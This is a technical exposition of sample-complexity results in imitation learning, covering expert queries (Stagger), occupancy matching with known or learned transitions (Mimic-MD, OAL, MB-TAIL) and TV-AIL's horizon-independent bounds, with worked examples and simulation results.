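Annotating an episode requires different work from the expert than giving a demonstration. The 2,000 annotated episodes in the running example contain 200,000 expert answers, each about a state the learner reached through its own actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that labelling every state takes substantial expert effort. It describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests help only in states that look unfamiliar (several trained policies disagree there) or risky (the estimated chance of completing the task is low).

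Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, build this cost into the theory. One recorded state-action pair in a demonstration costs 1, and one answer to a query costs C, where C is at least 1. Their algorithm, Stagger (short for State-wise DAgger), asks one question per episode:

1. The learner runs its current policy for a whole episode.
2. It picks one of the visited states uniformly at random and asks the expert what to do there.
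3. It updates its weights on the candidate policies at once, before the next episode.

At the end, the learner draws one of the policies it used and follows it for the whole episode. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class, then after m answers the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

μH · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/m.

The elimination argument also applies here, with one set of candidates for all steps. The average error rate on the learner's states falls like log|Π|/m. By the performance difference lemma, the gap between the expert's and the learner's performance is at most μH times this rate.

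The learner could have bought Cm/H demonstrations for the price of m answers. Cloning from that many demonstrations has a gap of order RH log|Π|/(Cm), where R is the largest possible total reward. Stagger's bound is better if C is well below R/μ. In the running example with μ = 1, cloning becomes the cheaper choice only when an answer costs more than about 100 times as much as a recorded action. If one mistake can lose the whole return, R/μ is 1 and the bounds give no reason to prefer Stagger.

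This table lists how many expert actions, recorded or queried, the running example requires at μ = 1, ignoring constants. The figures use log|Π|, so they are slightly lower than those based on S.

| Policy class | Cloning | DAgger, whole episodes | Stagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 140,000 | 140,000 | 1,400 |
| Separate rule per step | 14 million | 140,000 | 140,000 |

DAgger already achieves the whole saving when each step has a separate rule, because an answer about one step carries no information about the others. With a stationary policy, labelling whole episodes saves nothing over cloning, which is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that queries give no uniform improvement per episode when the steps share parameters. Stagger saves answers in this case because it updates after each one, whereas a learner that labels whole episodes collects 100 answers about the same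 policy before it can update.

Li and Zhang also analyse Tragger, a variant that labels whole episodes. It draws one candidate at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. After n episodes, its gap is at most 2R(log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/n, which matches the order of the best cloning bound without any assumption about μ. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) takes a similar whole-trajectory approach for experts whose answers are noisy.

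Stagger needs few answers from the expert but many environment episodes, because it runs a whole episode for each answer. In the table's second row, it runs 140,000 episodes, compared with 1,400 for DAgger. Li and Zhang do not count these episodes against Stagger, which is reasonable in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot. They observe that at μ = 1 some problems require at least on the order of H/ε answers, but they leave lower bounds for other values of μ and for general policy classes open, so it is unknown whether Stagger's number of answers is optimal in general.

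The experiments compared Stagger with cloning on four simulated walking and running tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with episodes of 1,000 steps. With half as many labels, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several tasks. It was still worthwhile at C = 3 on the Walker task, but the gains were smaller on the easier Ant and Hopper tasks. Tragger did worse than Stagger and often worse than cloning. Its early policies spent whole episodes in uninformative states, and the expert had to label all those states. These tasks have continuous actions, which the theorems do not cover, so the experiments support the general idea more than the exact bounds.

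### Combining demonstrations with questions

Stagger starts with no knowledge of the task, so its first questions may concern states that a competent policy would never visit. Warm-Stagger begins with N demonstrations, discards every candidate that disagrees with any of them, and then runs Stagger on the rest. Its gap is at most of order

min( R log(|Π̃|/δ)/N, μH log(|Π_bc|/δ)/m ),

where Π_bc is the set of remaining candidates. Π̃ contains every policy that can be assembled by taking each step's rule from any member of Π. Its log-size can be up to H times that of Π, in which case the first term is worse than the bound for cloning alone. Li and Zhang conjecture that log|Π| would be enough. The learner doesn't have to know R or μ in advance, as it would if it chose between cloning and Stagger by comparing their bounds.

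This guarantee ensures only that the combination is not much worse than the better of its two parts, but Li and Zhang also construct a problem where the combination is far better than both. The expert spends most of its time on a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal, and sometimes moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where the learner remains until it takes the one action that leads back to the edge. There are far more slope states than edge states.

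With 200 edge states, 32,000 slope states and a horizon of 100, cloning from fewer than 200 demonstrations loses at least half the return with probability at least one half, according to the paper's proof. The same is true of Stagger with up to 1,666 answers, because its early policies fall off the edge before it can learn much. Warm-Stagger matches the expert with probability at least one half after 17 demonstrations and at most three answers. The demonstrations cover the edge, and the learner soon makes a mistake on the slope and ends up in the rest area. It then spends most of the episode there, so a randomly chosen question is likely to be about how to leave. Once it knows how, it doesn't need to learn the 32,000 slope states, because passing through the rest area still earns full reward.

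A simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, this time with reward only on the edge, showed the same pattern. Starting from 800 recorded state-action pairs, Warm-Stagger needed far fewer expert actions than either method alone. With only 200 pairs, it still had to explore the edge before it could benefit from the slope.

The advantage was smaller on the MuJoCo tasks. Li and Zhang allowed 400 expert actions on the two easier tasks and 1,200 on the two harder ones, and used between an eighth and a half of them for demonstrations. When each answer counted as one recorded action, Warm-Stagger performed about as well as Stagger. When each answer counted as two, Warm-Stagger did better than both cloning and Stagger if the share of demonstrations was well chosen.

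## Knowing or learning how the environment responds

A learner that knows the transitions can work out where any policy would lead, even in states that no demonstration contains. It still doesn't know what the expert would do there, but it can plan a way back to the states the expert usually visits. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, compare this to a driver who has gone off the road and has to know how the car will respond in order to get back on.

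Cloning doesn't use this knowledge. If the expert is deterministic, every policy that agrees with the demonstrations makes them equally likely, whatever it does in states they don't cover. Maximum likelihood therefore doesn't favor a policy that recovers from mistakes over one that doesn't.

### The noise in plain occupancy matching

The simplest way to use the transitions is to count how often the demonstrations visit each state-action pair at each step, then choose the policy whose computed occupancy is closest to these frequencies. With a deterministic expert, the frequencies at each step have a total error of about √(S/N). The expert's policy is among the candidates, so the chosen policy's occupancy is at least as close to the frequencies as the expert's, and the imitation gap is at most twice the frequencies' total error. Summed over H steps, this gives the gap of order H√(S/N) from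 the first section. No analysis of this method can improve the bound in the worst case, but Xu and colleagues found in simulations that the gap barely grew with the horizon on a special class of problems covered in the next section.

This method's weakness is that it imitates chance variation in the demonstrations. Suppose each episode is equally likely to start in either of two states, and 53 of 100 demonstrations start in the first. The learner knows the two states are equally likely, but the method still treats the three extra visits as part of the expert's behaviour. It may reject an action the expert demonstrated if a different action brings the frequencies closer to the counts.

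### Mimic-MD: copy first, match the rest

Rajaraman and colleagues avoid most of this noise with an algorithm called Mimic-MD (for "minimum distance"). It works as follows for a deterministic expert.

1. The learner splits the N demonstrations at random into two halves. A state is "recorded" at a given step if some demonstration in the first half visits it at that step.
2. The learner keeps only the policies that copy the expert in every recorded state.
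3. All these policies behave exactly like the expert until an episode reaches an unrecorded state. The learner can therefore simulate any one of them, or calculate from the transitions, to find how often the expert visits each state in episodes that have stayed within the recorded states. This part of the occupancy is the same for every remaining candidate, so it needs no matching.
4. For episodes that have left the recorded states, the learner counts how often the expert visits each state-action pair in the second half of the demonstrations.
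5. It returns the policy whose own occupancy, in episodes that have left the recorded states, is closest to these counts.

Step 4 requires demonstrations that the learner has held back, because the demonstrations in the first half, by definition, never leave the recorded states and so can't show what the expert does after leaving them.

### Where the power 3/2 comes from

At any one step, the expert is in an unrecorded state with probability of order S/N, so the probability that it has visited one by step h is at most of order Sh/N. The learner has to estimate only this small share of the occupancy by counting.

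The observed frequency of an event with probability p is off by about √(p/N) after N episodes. For S states whose probabilities add up to Sh/N, the errors are largest when the states are equally likely, and then they add up to

√(S/N) · √(Sh/N) = S√h/N.

In plain matching the second factor is 1, because the learner estimates the whole occupancy from counts. In cloning, the loss at step h can be as large as Sh/N, the full probability of having left the recorded states. Adding up S√h/N over all H steps gives a total of order SH^(3/2)/N. The full guarantee for Mimic-MD is

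expected gap ≤ order of min( H, H√(S/N), SH^(3/2)/N ).

The middle term is the smaller of the last two while N is below SH, which is 2,000 in the running example. Here is how many demonstrations each method needs there:

| Target gap | Cloning | Plain occupancy matching | Mimic-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 million | 20 million | 200,000 |

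At this size, the constants affect which method has the better guarantee. With those in the 2020 proof, Mimic-MD's bound is (16/3)·SH^(3/2)/N, so it needs about 107,000 demonstrations for a gap of 1, compared with 89,000 for cloning, and has the better guarantee only for horizons above 144. But the proof's constants are rounded up generously, and carrying the constants through the steps above gives about 36,000 demonstrations for Mimic-MD. The theorem's guarantee for a single dataset, with a failure probability of 5%, includes logarithmic terms that make the bound roughly ten times larger in the running example.

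The result also assumes a deterministic expert. For stochastic experts, the 2020 paper's best bound with known transitions is the same as the one for cloning, of order SH² log(N)/N.

### Computing the policy

In the 2020 paper, the last step of Mimic-MD is an awkward optimisation problem. The probability of an episode is a product of up to H action probabilities, and in general nobody knows how to optimise such polynomials quickly. Rajaraman and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2021 by choosing the occupancy directly instead of the policy. Let q_h(s, a) be the occupancy the learner wants. It is achievable if it satisfies four conditions:

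- At the first step, the values for each state add up to the probability of starting there.
- At every later step, the values for each state add up to the probability of arriving there, given the values one step earlier and the transitions.
- In recorded states, every action except the expert's has the value zero.
- No value is negative.

All four conditions are linear in q, and the distance to the counts is a sum of absolute values, so the problem is a linear program. It has on the order of SAH variables, or 4,000 in the running example, which is small for a standard solver. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over actions gives the probability of taking action a in state s at step h.

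An approximate solution is also good enough. If the learner's distance to the counts exceeds the minimum by some amount, the bound on the gap rises by at most that amount. Small errors in the transition probabilities have a similarly limited effect.

Replay estimation, which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a practical method related to Mimic-MD. It needs a simulator but no table of transition probabilities. The learner repeatedly executes recorded expert actions in the simulator and averages over these runs, which gives a smoother estimate of the expert's occupancy than the demonstrations alone. The learner then uses adversarial imitation to match that estimate. The method extends to problems with too many states to list.

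### How much of the cost is unavoidable

The 2020 paper proves that for any learner, even one that knows the transitions, there is a problem on which its expected gap is of order SH/N. In the problem used to prove this, each episode starts in a random state and stays there whatever the learner does, so knowing the transitions doesn't help. Only the expert's action earns a reward, so the learner has to guess at every step if no demonstration started in that state.

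This left a factor of √H between the upper and lower bounds. The 2021 paper closes this gap in the dependence on the horizon, using a problem with a waiting state, a fork and two final states. At each step, the environment moves the learner from the waiting state to the fork with probability 1/N. At the fork, each of two actions leads to a different final state, where the learner stays until the episode ends. One of the final states gives a reward of 1 per step. The expert's choice at the fork varies arbitrarily from step to step.

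At any step, the probability that no demonstration is at the fork is more than a third, so the expert's choice is unknown at a constant fraction of the steps. A sensible learner might go each way half the time at these steps. But if the expert's choices resemble coin tosses, then over H steps the number of times it chose the first final state will differ from half by order √H. Each choice affects only one episode in N, so the learner's probability of reaching the rewarded state is off by about √H/N. The same happens at earlier steps, with an error of √h/N at step h, and adding these errors gives H^(3/2)/N.

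The learner never sees rewards, so it doesn't know which state gives reward and can't favour that state to be safe. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, when N is at least 6H, every learner has a gap of at least order H^(3/2)/N with constant probability on some problem with three states. (They reduce four states to three by merging the waiting state with the final ones.) The transitions and rewards are the same at every step, so the difficulty comes entirely from the expert changing its behaviour over time. With only two states, the difficulty disappears, and Mimic-MD has a gap of order H log(H)/N.

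The dependence on S remains open. The upper bound is SH^(3/2)/N and the lower bounds are SH/N and H^(3/2)/N, but neither paper has a lower bound that combines the factor S with the power 3/2. In the running example, the lower bounds give about 2,000 and 1,000 demonstrations, and the upper bound gives 20,000. Later descriptions sometimes leave out this gap. Slides by Xu and colleagues for their 2023 paper list the lower bound as SH^(3/2)/ε, but the 2021 theorem contains no factor S.

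Even the power of H in the expected gap is unknown. At the fork, a learner that goes each way half the time can gain as much as it loses on average, so the H^(3/2) lower bound applies only to the gap on a single dataset. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether some policy achieves an expected gap of order SH/N, which would mean that errors do not compound on average when the transitions are known.

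### Imitation as estimation of the expert's return

The proof of the lower bound uses the fact that imitating the expert is at least as hard as estimating its return. Suppose a learner guarantees a gap of at most ε under every reward function with values between 0 and 1. If r is such a function, so is 1 − r, and a return of J under r becomes H − J under 1 − r. Applying the guarantee to both functions shows that the learner's return under r is within ε of the expert's. Once r is specified, the learner can compute its own return, which estimates the expert's return to within ε.

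The converse also holds, up to a factor of 2. Suppose that Ĵ_r estimates the expert's return to within ε for all reward functions r at once. Then the policy that solves

min over π, max over r, of Ĵ_r − J_r(π)

has a gap of at most 2ε.

This formula covers many adversarial methods, which differ in how they estimate the expert's return. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, corresponds to using the raw frequencies from the demonstrations. Mimic-MD uses a better estimate, because it computes part of the return from the transitions. The difference between H√(S/N) and SH^(3/2)/N therefore comes from the quality of this estimate, and changing the min-max procedure alone could not remove it.

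### If the expert is known to be optimal

The fork problem is hard because the expert's choices are arbitrary. If the learner also knew that the expert was optimal for the true reward, a single demonstration that reached the fork would show which final state gives reward, and the learner could always go there.

The expert's optimality also helps when the rewards are more complicated. No policy can beat an optimal expert, so the gap is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a gap that averages x exceeds 100x in at most 1% of datasets. The learner therefore only has to get its occupancy right on average. In the fork problem, Rajaraman and colleagues obtain a gap of order H log(NH)/N with probability 0.99, which removes a factor of √H, ignoring the logarithm.

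In their policy for a single final state at the last step, for example, the learner counts how often the expert chose each direction at the fork, pooling all the steps, and then chooses randomly in those proportions. The learner may be wrong at every step, but its average probability of ending up in that state is within order 1/N of the expert's.

The Mimic-Mixture algorithm extends this to any one target state in any problem with known transitions. It computes two policies that copy the expert's known actions, one that reaches the target as often as possible and one that reaches it as rarely as possible. It then mixes the two so that the average probability of reaching the target is within order 1/N of the expert's, whatever the horizon. For problems with three states where only the last step gives a reward, this yields a gap of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, with probability 0.99.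 If the expert need not be optimal, no method can guarantee a gap below order √H/N for these problems. But the mixture depends on the target, so the result does not extend to problems where many states matter at once.

This benefit requires both kinds of knowledge. In the hard problem for cloning with unknown transitions, the gap is still of order SH²/N even though the expert is optimal.

### Learning the transitions by exploring

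If the learner doesn't know the transitions, it has to estimate them. Some early methods did this from demonstrations alone and needed an enormous number of them. Xu and colleagues list a bound of order H²S/ε² + H⁸S³A/ε⁵ for one such method, feature expectation matching, which comes to about 10²⁰ demonstrations in the running example. Environment episodes are a far better source, because the learner can choose its actions and visit states that the expert avoids.

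Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game between a policy and an invented cost function, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Older methods solved a complete planning problem in every round of the game. Their algorithm, called OAL, makes only a small change to each side after every episode:

1. The learner runs its current policy for one episode and updates its estimates of the transitions.
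2. It computes the expected future cost of each action, and subtracts a bonus from actions that it has rarely tried, so that they look cheaper than they probably are.
3. It shifts probability towards actions with a lower expected cost.
4. It raises the cost of state-action pairs that its policy visits more often than the demonstrations do, and lowers the cost of pairs that its policy visits less often. Costs always stay between 0 and 1.

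The bonus makes the learner explore. Abbeel and Ng had argued earlier that an apprentice needs no encouragement to explore, but their guarantee assumed enough demonstrations to estimate the transitions wherever the expert goes. Shani and colleagues ran OAL with and without the bonus on a small tabular problem, averaging over 400 random seeds. The bonus lowered the total loss during training at every number of demonstrations they tried, and it still helped when they used the demonstrations to initialise the transition estimates.

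Their theorem bounds the regret, the total by which the learner falls short of the expert over K training episodes under the worst cost function. After division by K, the average gap is at most of order

√(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N).

More episodes shrink only the first term, because the second comes from error in the demonstrated frequencies. In *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions (Supplementary Material)*, Xu and colleagues show that the second term improves to H√(S/N) for deterministic experts. They convert the regret bound into a requirement of SH²/ε² demonstrations and H⁴S²A/ε² episodes for a policy drawn at random from those the learner used.

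In the running example, OAL therefore needs 200,000 demonstrations and 80 billion episodes for a gap of 1. Cloning needs the same number of demonstrations and no episodes, so OAL, like plain occupancy matching, has the better guarantee only for larger gaps. Another advantage of OAL is that its bound covers the learner's performance during training, which matters for a car that learns on real roads.

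Shani and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on simulated walking and running tasks, with ten demonstrations per task. It did at least as well as GAIL. Cost functions that were linear in the state features worked almost as well as neural networks.

### MB-TAIL: build a model, then imitate inside it

Xu and colleagues separate exploration from imitation in MB-TAIL (model-based transition-aware adversarial imitation learning). It begins with reward-free exploration, a reinforcement learning technique in which the learner builds a model of the environment without being given a reward function. For any policy and any reward function, the return computed in the model must be close to the true return.

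The RF-Express algorithm does this by treating uncertainty as a reward. For every state, action and step, it computes a bound on the error in the model's estimate of returns from that point on. The bound is large for actions that have been tried only a few times and for actions that lead towards little-explored states. In each episode, the learner takes the action with the largest bound at every step. It stops exploring when the bound at the start of the episode is small enough.

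Adversarial imitation needs a model that predicts returns well for every reward function, because the inner step of the min-max problem may select any of them. The largest difference in return over these reward functions equals the summed difference in occupancy, so a model that predicts all returns well also predicts all occupancies well.

After exploring, MB-TAIL follows Mimic-MD except in how it estimates the expert's occupancy. Mimic-MD computes exactly how often the expert visits each state without leaving the recorded states. MB-TAIL instead clones the first half of the demonstrations, runs the cloned policy in the real environment, and counts visits only until an episode leaves the recorded states, where the clone and the expert behave identically. Like Mimic-MD, it estimates the rest of the occupancy from the held-out demonstrations. It then searches for the policy whose occupancy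 in the model best matches the combined estimate.

The errors of the three stages add up in a simple way. Suppose the estimate of the expert's occupancy is off by at most e_1 in total, the model mispredicts returns by at most e_2, and the search for the best match stops within e_3 of the optimum. The imitation gap is then at most

2e_1 + 2e_2 + e_3.

The first two errors count twice because they affect both the expert and the learner. The learner may look closer to the estimate than it is, and the estimate may differ from the expert's true occupancy.

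Ignoring logarithmic factors, MB-TAIL needs on the order of SH^(3/2)/ε demonstrations and H³S²A/ε² episodes. The table gives both numbers for the running example, with a target gap of 1.

| Method | Demonstrations | Environment episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 200,000 | None |
| OAL | 200,000 | 80 billion |
| MB-TAIL | 20,000 | 800 million |

MB-TAIL thus needs the same number of demonstrations, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as Mimic-MD needs when it knows the transitions exactly. In this sense, a learner that can explore enough needs no extra demonstrations when it doesn't know the transitions.

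### Why the two costs depend differently on accuracy

The number of demonstrations is proportional to 1/ε and the number of episodes to 1/ε². If the target falls from 1 to 0.1, the running example needs 10 times as many demonstrations (200,000) but 100 times as many episodes (80 billion).

With a deterministic expert, each new demonstration shrinks the set of unrecorded states, so the learner must estimate a smaller share p of the occupancy by counting. Because p falls like 1/N with the number of demonstrations N, the error, which is of order √(p/N), also falls like 1/N.

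Transitions are random, so the learner can't tell where an action leads from a single outcome. It has to estimate the probability of each possible next state, and the error of these estimates shrinks like 1/√K. No quantity corresponding to p falls as the learner explores, because the learner needs the full set of probabilities for each action, however often it has tried that action.

The number of next states also explains the factor S² in the number of episodes. The model must describe S possible outcomes for each of SA state-action pairs, accurately enough for any reward function. A reinforcement learner that observes the true reward needs only on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, or 40 million in the running example, because its predictions must be accurate for just one reward function. Hiding the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes by S, which is 20 here.

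In the running example, MB-TAIL needs 180,000 fewer demonstrations than cloning but uses 800 million episodes of interaction, or about 4,400 for each demonstration saved. That may be worthwhile with a fast simulator, which at a million steps per second would run 800 million 100-step episodes in about 22 hours. It would be infeasible on a physical robot. The number of episodes per demonstration saved is roughly HSA/ε, so the tradeoff gets worse as the target error ε shrinks.

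These are worst-case figures, and easier problems can need far fewer episodes. Xu and colleagues simulated a problem of the type where cloning is quadratic in the horizon, in which any wrong action leads to a permanent bad state. MB-TAIL outperformed the other methods they compared once it had more than 500 episodes. A model of this environment is easy to learn because a wrong action always has the same result.

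MB-TAIL is impractical for problems with very many states unless the learner can group them, because its bound grows with S². Xu and colleagues extend the method to the case where a suitable grouping is supplied, and the numbers of demonstrations and interactions needed then depend on the number of groups instead of S. Li and colleagues extend the model-based approach to general function classes, and the number of episodes their method needs is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when demonstrations are few.

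## When the imitation gap does not grow with the horizon

The worst-case bound for plain occupancy matching is of order H√(S/N), so with one demonstration it is no better than the largest possible gap, H. Yet adversarial methods have often come close to the expert after a single demonstration of 1,000 steps. Xu and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen by proving a much better bound for a restricted class of problems.

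### One demonstration of a thousand steps

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot from the MuJoCo tasks. It earns reward for jumping forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Xu and colleagues trained it from a single demonstration at four horizons, using either behavioral cloning or an adversarial method called TV-AIL. The imitation gaps are averages over five runs.

| Horizon | Expert's return | Gap, cloning | Gap, TV-AIL |
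|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 1,534 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 3,202 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,497 | 6,241 | −32 |

Behavioral cloning lost about 1% of the expert's return at a horizon of 100 steps and 96% at 2,000, while TV-AIL's imitation gap showed no trend with the horizon. Adding demonstrations reduced cloning's gap only slowly. With ten demonstrations and a horizon of 1,000, the gap was still 1,397.

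TV-AIL is the plain matching method from the previous section, and "TV" stands for total variation. It chooses the policy π that minimises

Σ |d_h^π(s, a) − d̂_h(s, a)|, summed over all steps, states and actions,

where d̂_h(s, a) is the share of demonstrations that are in state s and take action a at step h. On Hopper, neural networks represent the policy and the candidate reward function.

The same pattern appears without neural networks. Xu and colleagues built a tabular problem with 20 states and two actions, like the running example. It has one permanent bad state, like the hard problem for cloning, but its 19 good states are all equally likely. After one demonstration of 1,000 steps, cloning had a gap of 998.87 and TV-AIL had a gap of 0.71. TV-AIL's gap stayed at 0.71 when the horizon was doubled.

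We can reproduce cloning's result by hand. At each step, the demonstration shows the right action in one of the 19 good states and the learner guesses in the others, so the learner acts correctly with probability 1/19 + (18/19)·(1/2) = 10/19. Its expected return is 10/19 + (10/19)² + …, which never exceeds 1.12, however long the episode is.

TV-AIL's result is harder to explain. The single demonstration is in one state at each step, while the expert is equally likely to be in any of 19. The observed state frequencies therefore differ from the expert's probabilities by a total of 36/19 per step, or about 1,895 over the episode. The standard argument bounds the gap by twice this total, or about 3,789, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1,000.

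### Problems with a permanent bad state

The theorem covers what Xu and colleagues call MDPs with reachable bad absorbing states. A state is absorbing if no action leads out of it. They assume the following:

- Every state is either good or bad, and the expert only ever visits good ones.
- In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. No action earns anything in a bad state.
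- The expert's action always leads from a good state to a good state, and every good state is a possible outcome.
- Any other action in a good state leads to a bad state.
- Bad states lead only to bad states.

The expert's action can differ between states and between steps. The proof also extends to problems where the expert may choose at random among several safe actions, as long as the reward depends only on the state. The class includes the earlier hard problem, on which cloning has a gap of order SH²/N.

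If the learner knows the transitions, then for every problem in this class and every horizon, TV-AIL satisfies

expected gap ≤ order of min(1, √(S/N)).

With the running example's numbers, one demonstration is enough for a gap of 1. A gap of 0.1 takes about 2,000 demonstrations, compared with 2 million under the cloning bound.

### How later steps determine earlier actions

The reason is that a wrong action changes where the learner is at every later step, and TV-AIL has to match those steps too. The overlap at a step is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the smaller of the learner's occupancy and the observed frequency. The matching loss at that step is 2 × (1 − overlap), so TV-AIL searches for the policy with the largest total overlap across steps.

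1. To be in a good state, the learner must have taken the expert's action at every earlier step. It therefore visits each good state at most as often as the expert does.
2. The demonstrations contain only good states and the expert's actions, and visiting those pairs more often can never reduce the overlap. Hence no policy has more overlap at any step than the expert's own policy, whatever the demonstrations happen to contain.
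3. Now suppose a learner sometimes takes a wrong action before the last step. At the next step it is sometimes in a bad state, so its probabilities of being in the good states add up to less than 1. The observed frequencies add up to exactly 1, so the learner must visit at least one demonstrated state less often than the demonstrations do.
4. The expert's action could have led to that state, so the expert visits it more often than this learner does. The expert's policy therefore has strictly more overlap, and the learner's policy cannot be optimal.

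TV-AIL therefore takes the expert's action in every good state it can reach during the first H − 1 steps, including states that appear in no demonstration. Xu and colleagues prove this by backward induction from the end of the episode.

The last step is an exception, because a wrong action there has no later consequences and reduces the reward by at most 1. The whole imitation gap is the expected loss at this step, which is at most half the error in the observed frequencies there. That error is of order √(S/N).

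Cloning does not connect the steps in this way, because its objective does not depend on what the learner does in undemonstrated states. TV-AIL avoids the bad states because they never appear in the expert's data, so they need not be identified in advance.

### An example with two steps

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two good states, s_1 and s_2, one bad state b, and a horizon of 2. Each episode is equally likely to start in s_1 or s_2, and the expert's action is equally likely to lead to either. One of the two demonstrations stays in s_1 for both steps, and the other starts in s_1 and moves to s_2. Neither shows what to do in s_2 at the first step.

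Cloning starts in s_2 half the time and guesses wrong there half the time, so it makes a mistake in a quarter of episodes. Each mistake loses the reward of both steps, so the expected gap is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Suppose the TV-AIL learner copies the expert wherever it has data, and let β be the probability that it takes the expert's action in s_2 at the first step.

At step 1, both demonstrations are in s_1, but the learner is there only half the time, which gives a difference of 0.5. The learner spends the other half in s_2, which the demonstrations never visit, and this adds another 0.5 whichever action it takes. The loss is 1 for every β, so this step alone gives no reason to prefer either action.

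At step 2, the learner is in each good state with probability (1 + β)/4 and in b with probability (1 − β)/2. The observed frequencies are 1/2 for each good state and 0 for b. The three absolute differences add up to 1 − β, so the total loss is 2 − β.

| β | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 2 | Total loss | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 (as in cloning) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
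| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

TV-AIL chooses β = 1 and matches the expert exactly.

The problem with the last step would return if both demonstrations had stayed in s_1. Setting β = 1 would still minimise the loss, but the demonstrations would also not visit s_2 at step 2. The learner would be there half the time, and both actions would give the same loss, so it could lose up to 0.5.

### The last step, large datasets and imperfect optimisation

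In the 20-state problem, one demonstration leaves 18 of the 19 good states undemonstrated at the last step, so a policy that minimises the matching loss can have a gap anywhere between 0 and 0.95. TV-AIL's measured gap of 0.71 lies in this range, as do the gaps of three other adversarial methods that measure the difference between occupancies in other ways. At a horizon of 2,000, their gaps were 0.58 for feature expectation matching, 0.74 for GTAL and 0.95 for GAIL. The gap's independence from the horizon therefore does not come from using total variation.

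For very large datasets, the cloning bound SH²/N is smaller than √(S/N) because it shrinks faster as N grows. The two bounds cross at N = SH⁴, or 2 billion demonstrations in the running example, where both equal 0.0001. Xu and colleagues also give two ways to remove this disadvantage. The learner can use the cloned policy for the last step only, which reduces the gap to order min(1, S/N). Or it can also match the states that follow the last action, and then it recovers the expert's action at all H steps.

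A practical optimiser finds only an approximate minimum. Xu and colleagues show that if the matching loss exceeds the minimum by ε, the bound on the gap rises by at most order 8ε/c. Here c is the smallest probability that the learned policy gets from one good state to another by a given later step, after first taking the expert's action. The policy must also give the expert's action nonzero probability in at least one good state at every step. In the simulations, ε/c stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 for horizons from 100 to 2,000, so the extra term was about 3.5. This is larger than the measured gap but does not grow with the horizon.

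But this condition can be demanding. In the problem that is hard for cloning, each rare state has probability 1/(N + 1), so c is at most 1/(N + 1). The optimiser must then become more accurate as the dataset grows, or the guarantee gets worse.

### Problems whose states never connect

The argument fails if actions do not affect which states the learner visits, as in the previous section's problem, where each episode stays in its starting state. The learner's occupancy of each state is then fixed in advance, so later steps provide no information about earlier actions, and the task splits into H separate one-step problems. Xu and colleagues analyse TV-AIL on problems of this kind.

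TV-AIL can fail to copy the expert even in demonstrated states, as in the previous section's example with two equally likely starting states. If 4 of 10 demonstrations start in the first, a policy that takes the expert's action there only 80% of the time matches the observed frequency of 0.4 exactly. Its total loss is 0.2, the same as the expert's, but it earns 0.1 less reward per step, which can add up to a gap of 10 over 100 steps.

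On this class, TV-AIL's worst-case gap is of order min(H, H√(S/N)), which matches the general upper bound. The proof assumes that TV-AIL chooses at random among equally good policies. The expert's action is always among the best choices in a demonstrated state, so a learner that broke ties by copying the expert would have a gap of order SH/N. Li and colleagues (2025) point out that the lower bound of order min(H, H√(S/N)) applies to TV-AIL and not to every learner. But some growth with H is unavoidable, because the SH/N lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues covers every learner on such problems.

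Xu and colleagues confirmed the linear growth in simulations with 100 states. With 100 demonstrations, TV-AIL had a gap of 18 at a horizon of 100 and 360 at a horizon of 2,000. A policy that copied the expert in demonstrated states and guessed elsewhere would have almost the same gaps. Each state has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being missing from the data, and half the guesses are wrong, so this policy would lose about 18% of the return. The growth in these simulations therefore seems to come from missing states, and ties between policies seem to have made little difference.

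### How well Hopper fits the theory

Hopper clearly shares one feature with the theory, because the robot earns no more reward after a fall. Xu and colleagues note that Atari games such as Pong and Breakout have a similar structure. The theory's other assumptions fit less well.

In the theory, every action that differs from the expert's is fatal, but a robot can usually push off slightly harder or softer without falling. The theory extends to several safe actions only if they all earn the same reward, but in Hopper a robot that stays upright without moving forward earns less than the expert.

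The theory also requires that the expert's action can lead from any good state to any other, because the right action in an undemonstrated state increases the overlap only if it can bring the learner back to demonstrated states. In a deterministic environment, a learner that starts in an unfamiliar state might never reach a demonstrated one, and the matching loss would then be the same whether or not the learner fell. Hopper is close to deterministic. Its repeating motion and a neural network's tendency to treat similar states alike may connect its states well enough, but the theorem covers only the tabular case. Xu and colleagues leave the extension to function approximation open.

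**Known transitions.** On Hopper, the transitions are unknown, so TV-AIL has to run its policy to estimate the policy's occupancy. Xu and colleagues expect similar results if the estimate is accurate, but their theorem doesn't specify how many episodes that takes. As a rough guide, *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GAIL needs about 3 million interactions on tasks of this kind. If each interaction is one step, that is 3,000 full episodes of 1,000 steps.

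### Does cloning really fail from one demonstration?

*Rethinking ValueDice*, which shares several authors with the TV-AIL paper, also casts doubt on the comparison with cloning. In its experiments on MuJoCo locomotion tasks, cloning from one complete demonstration did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert.

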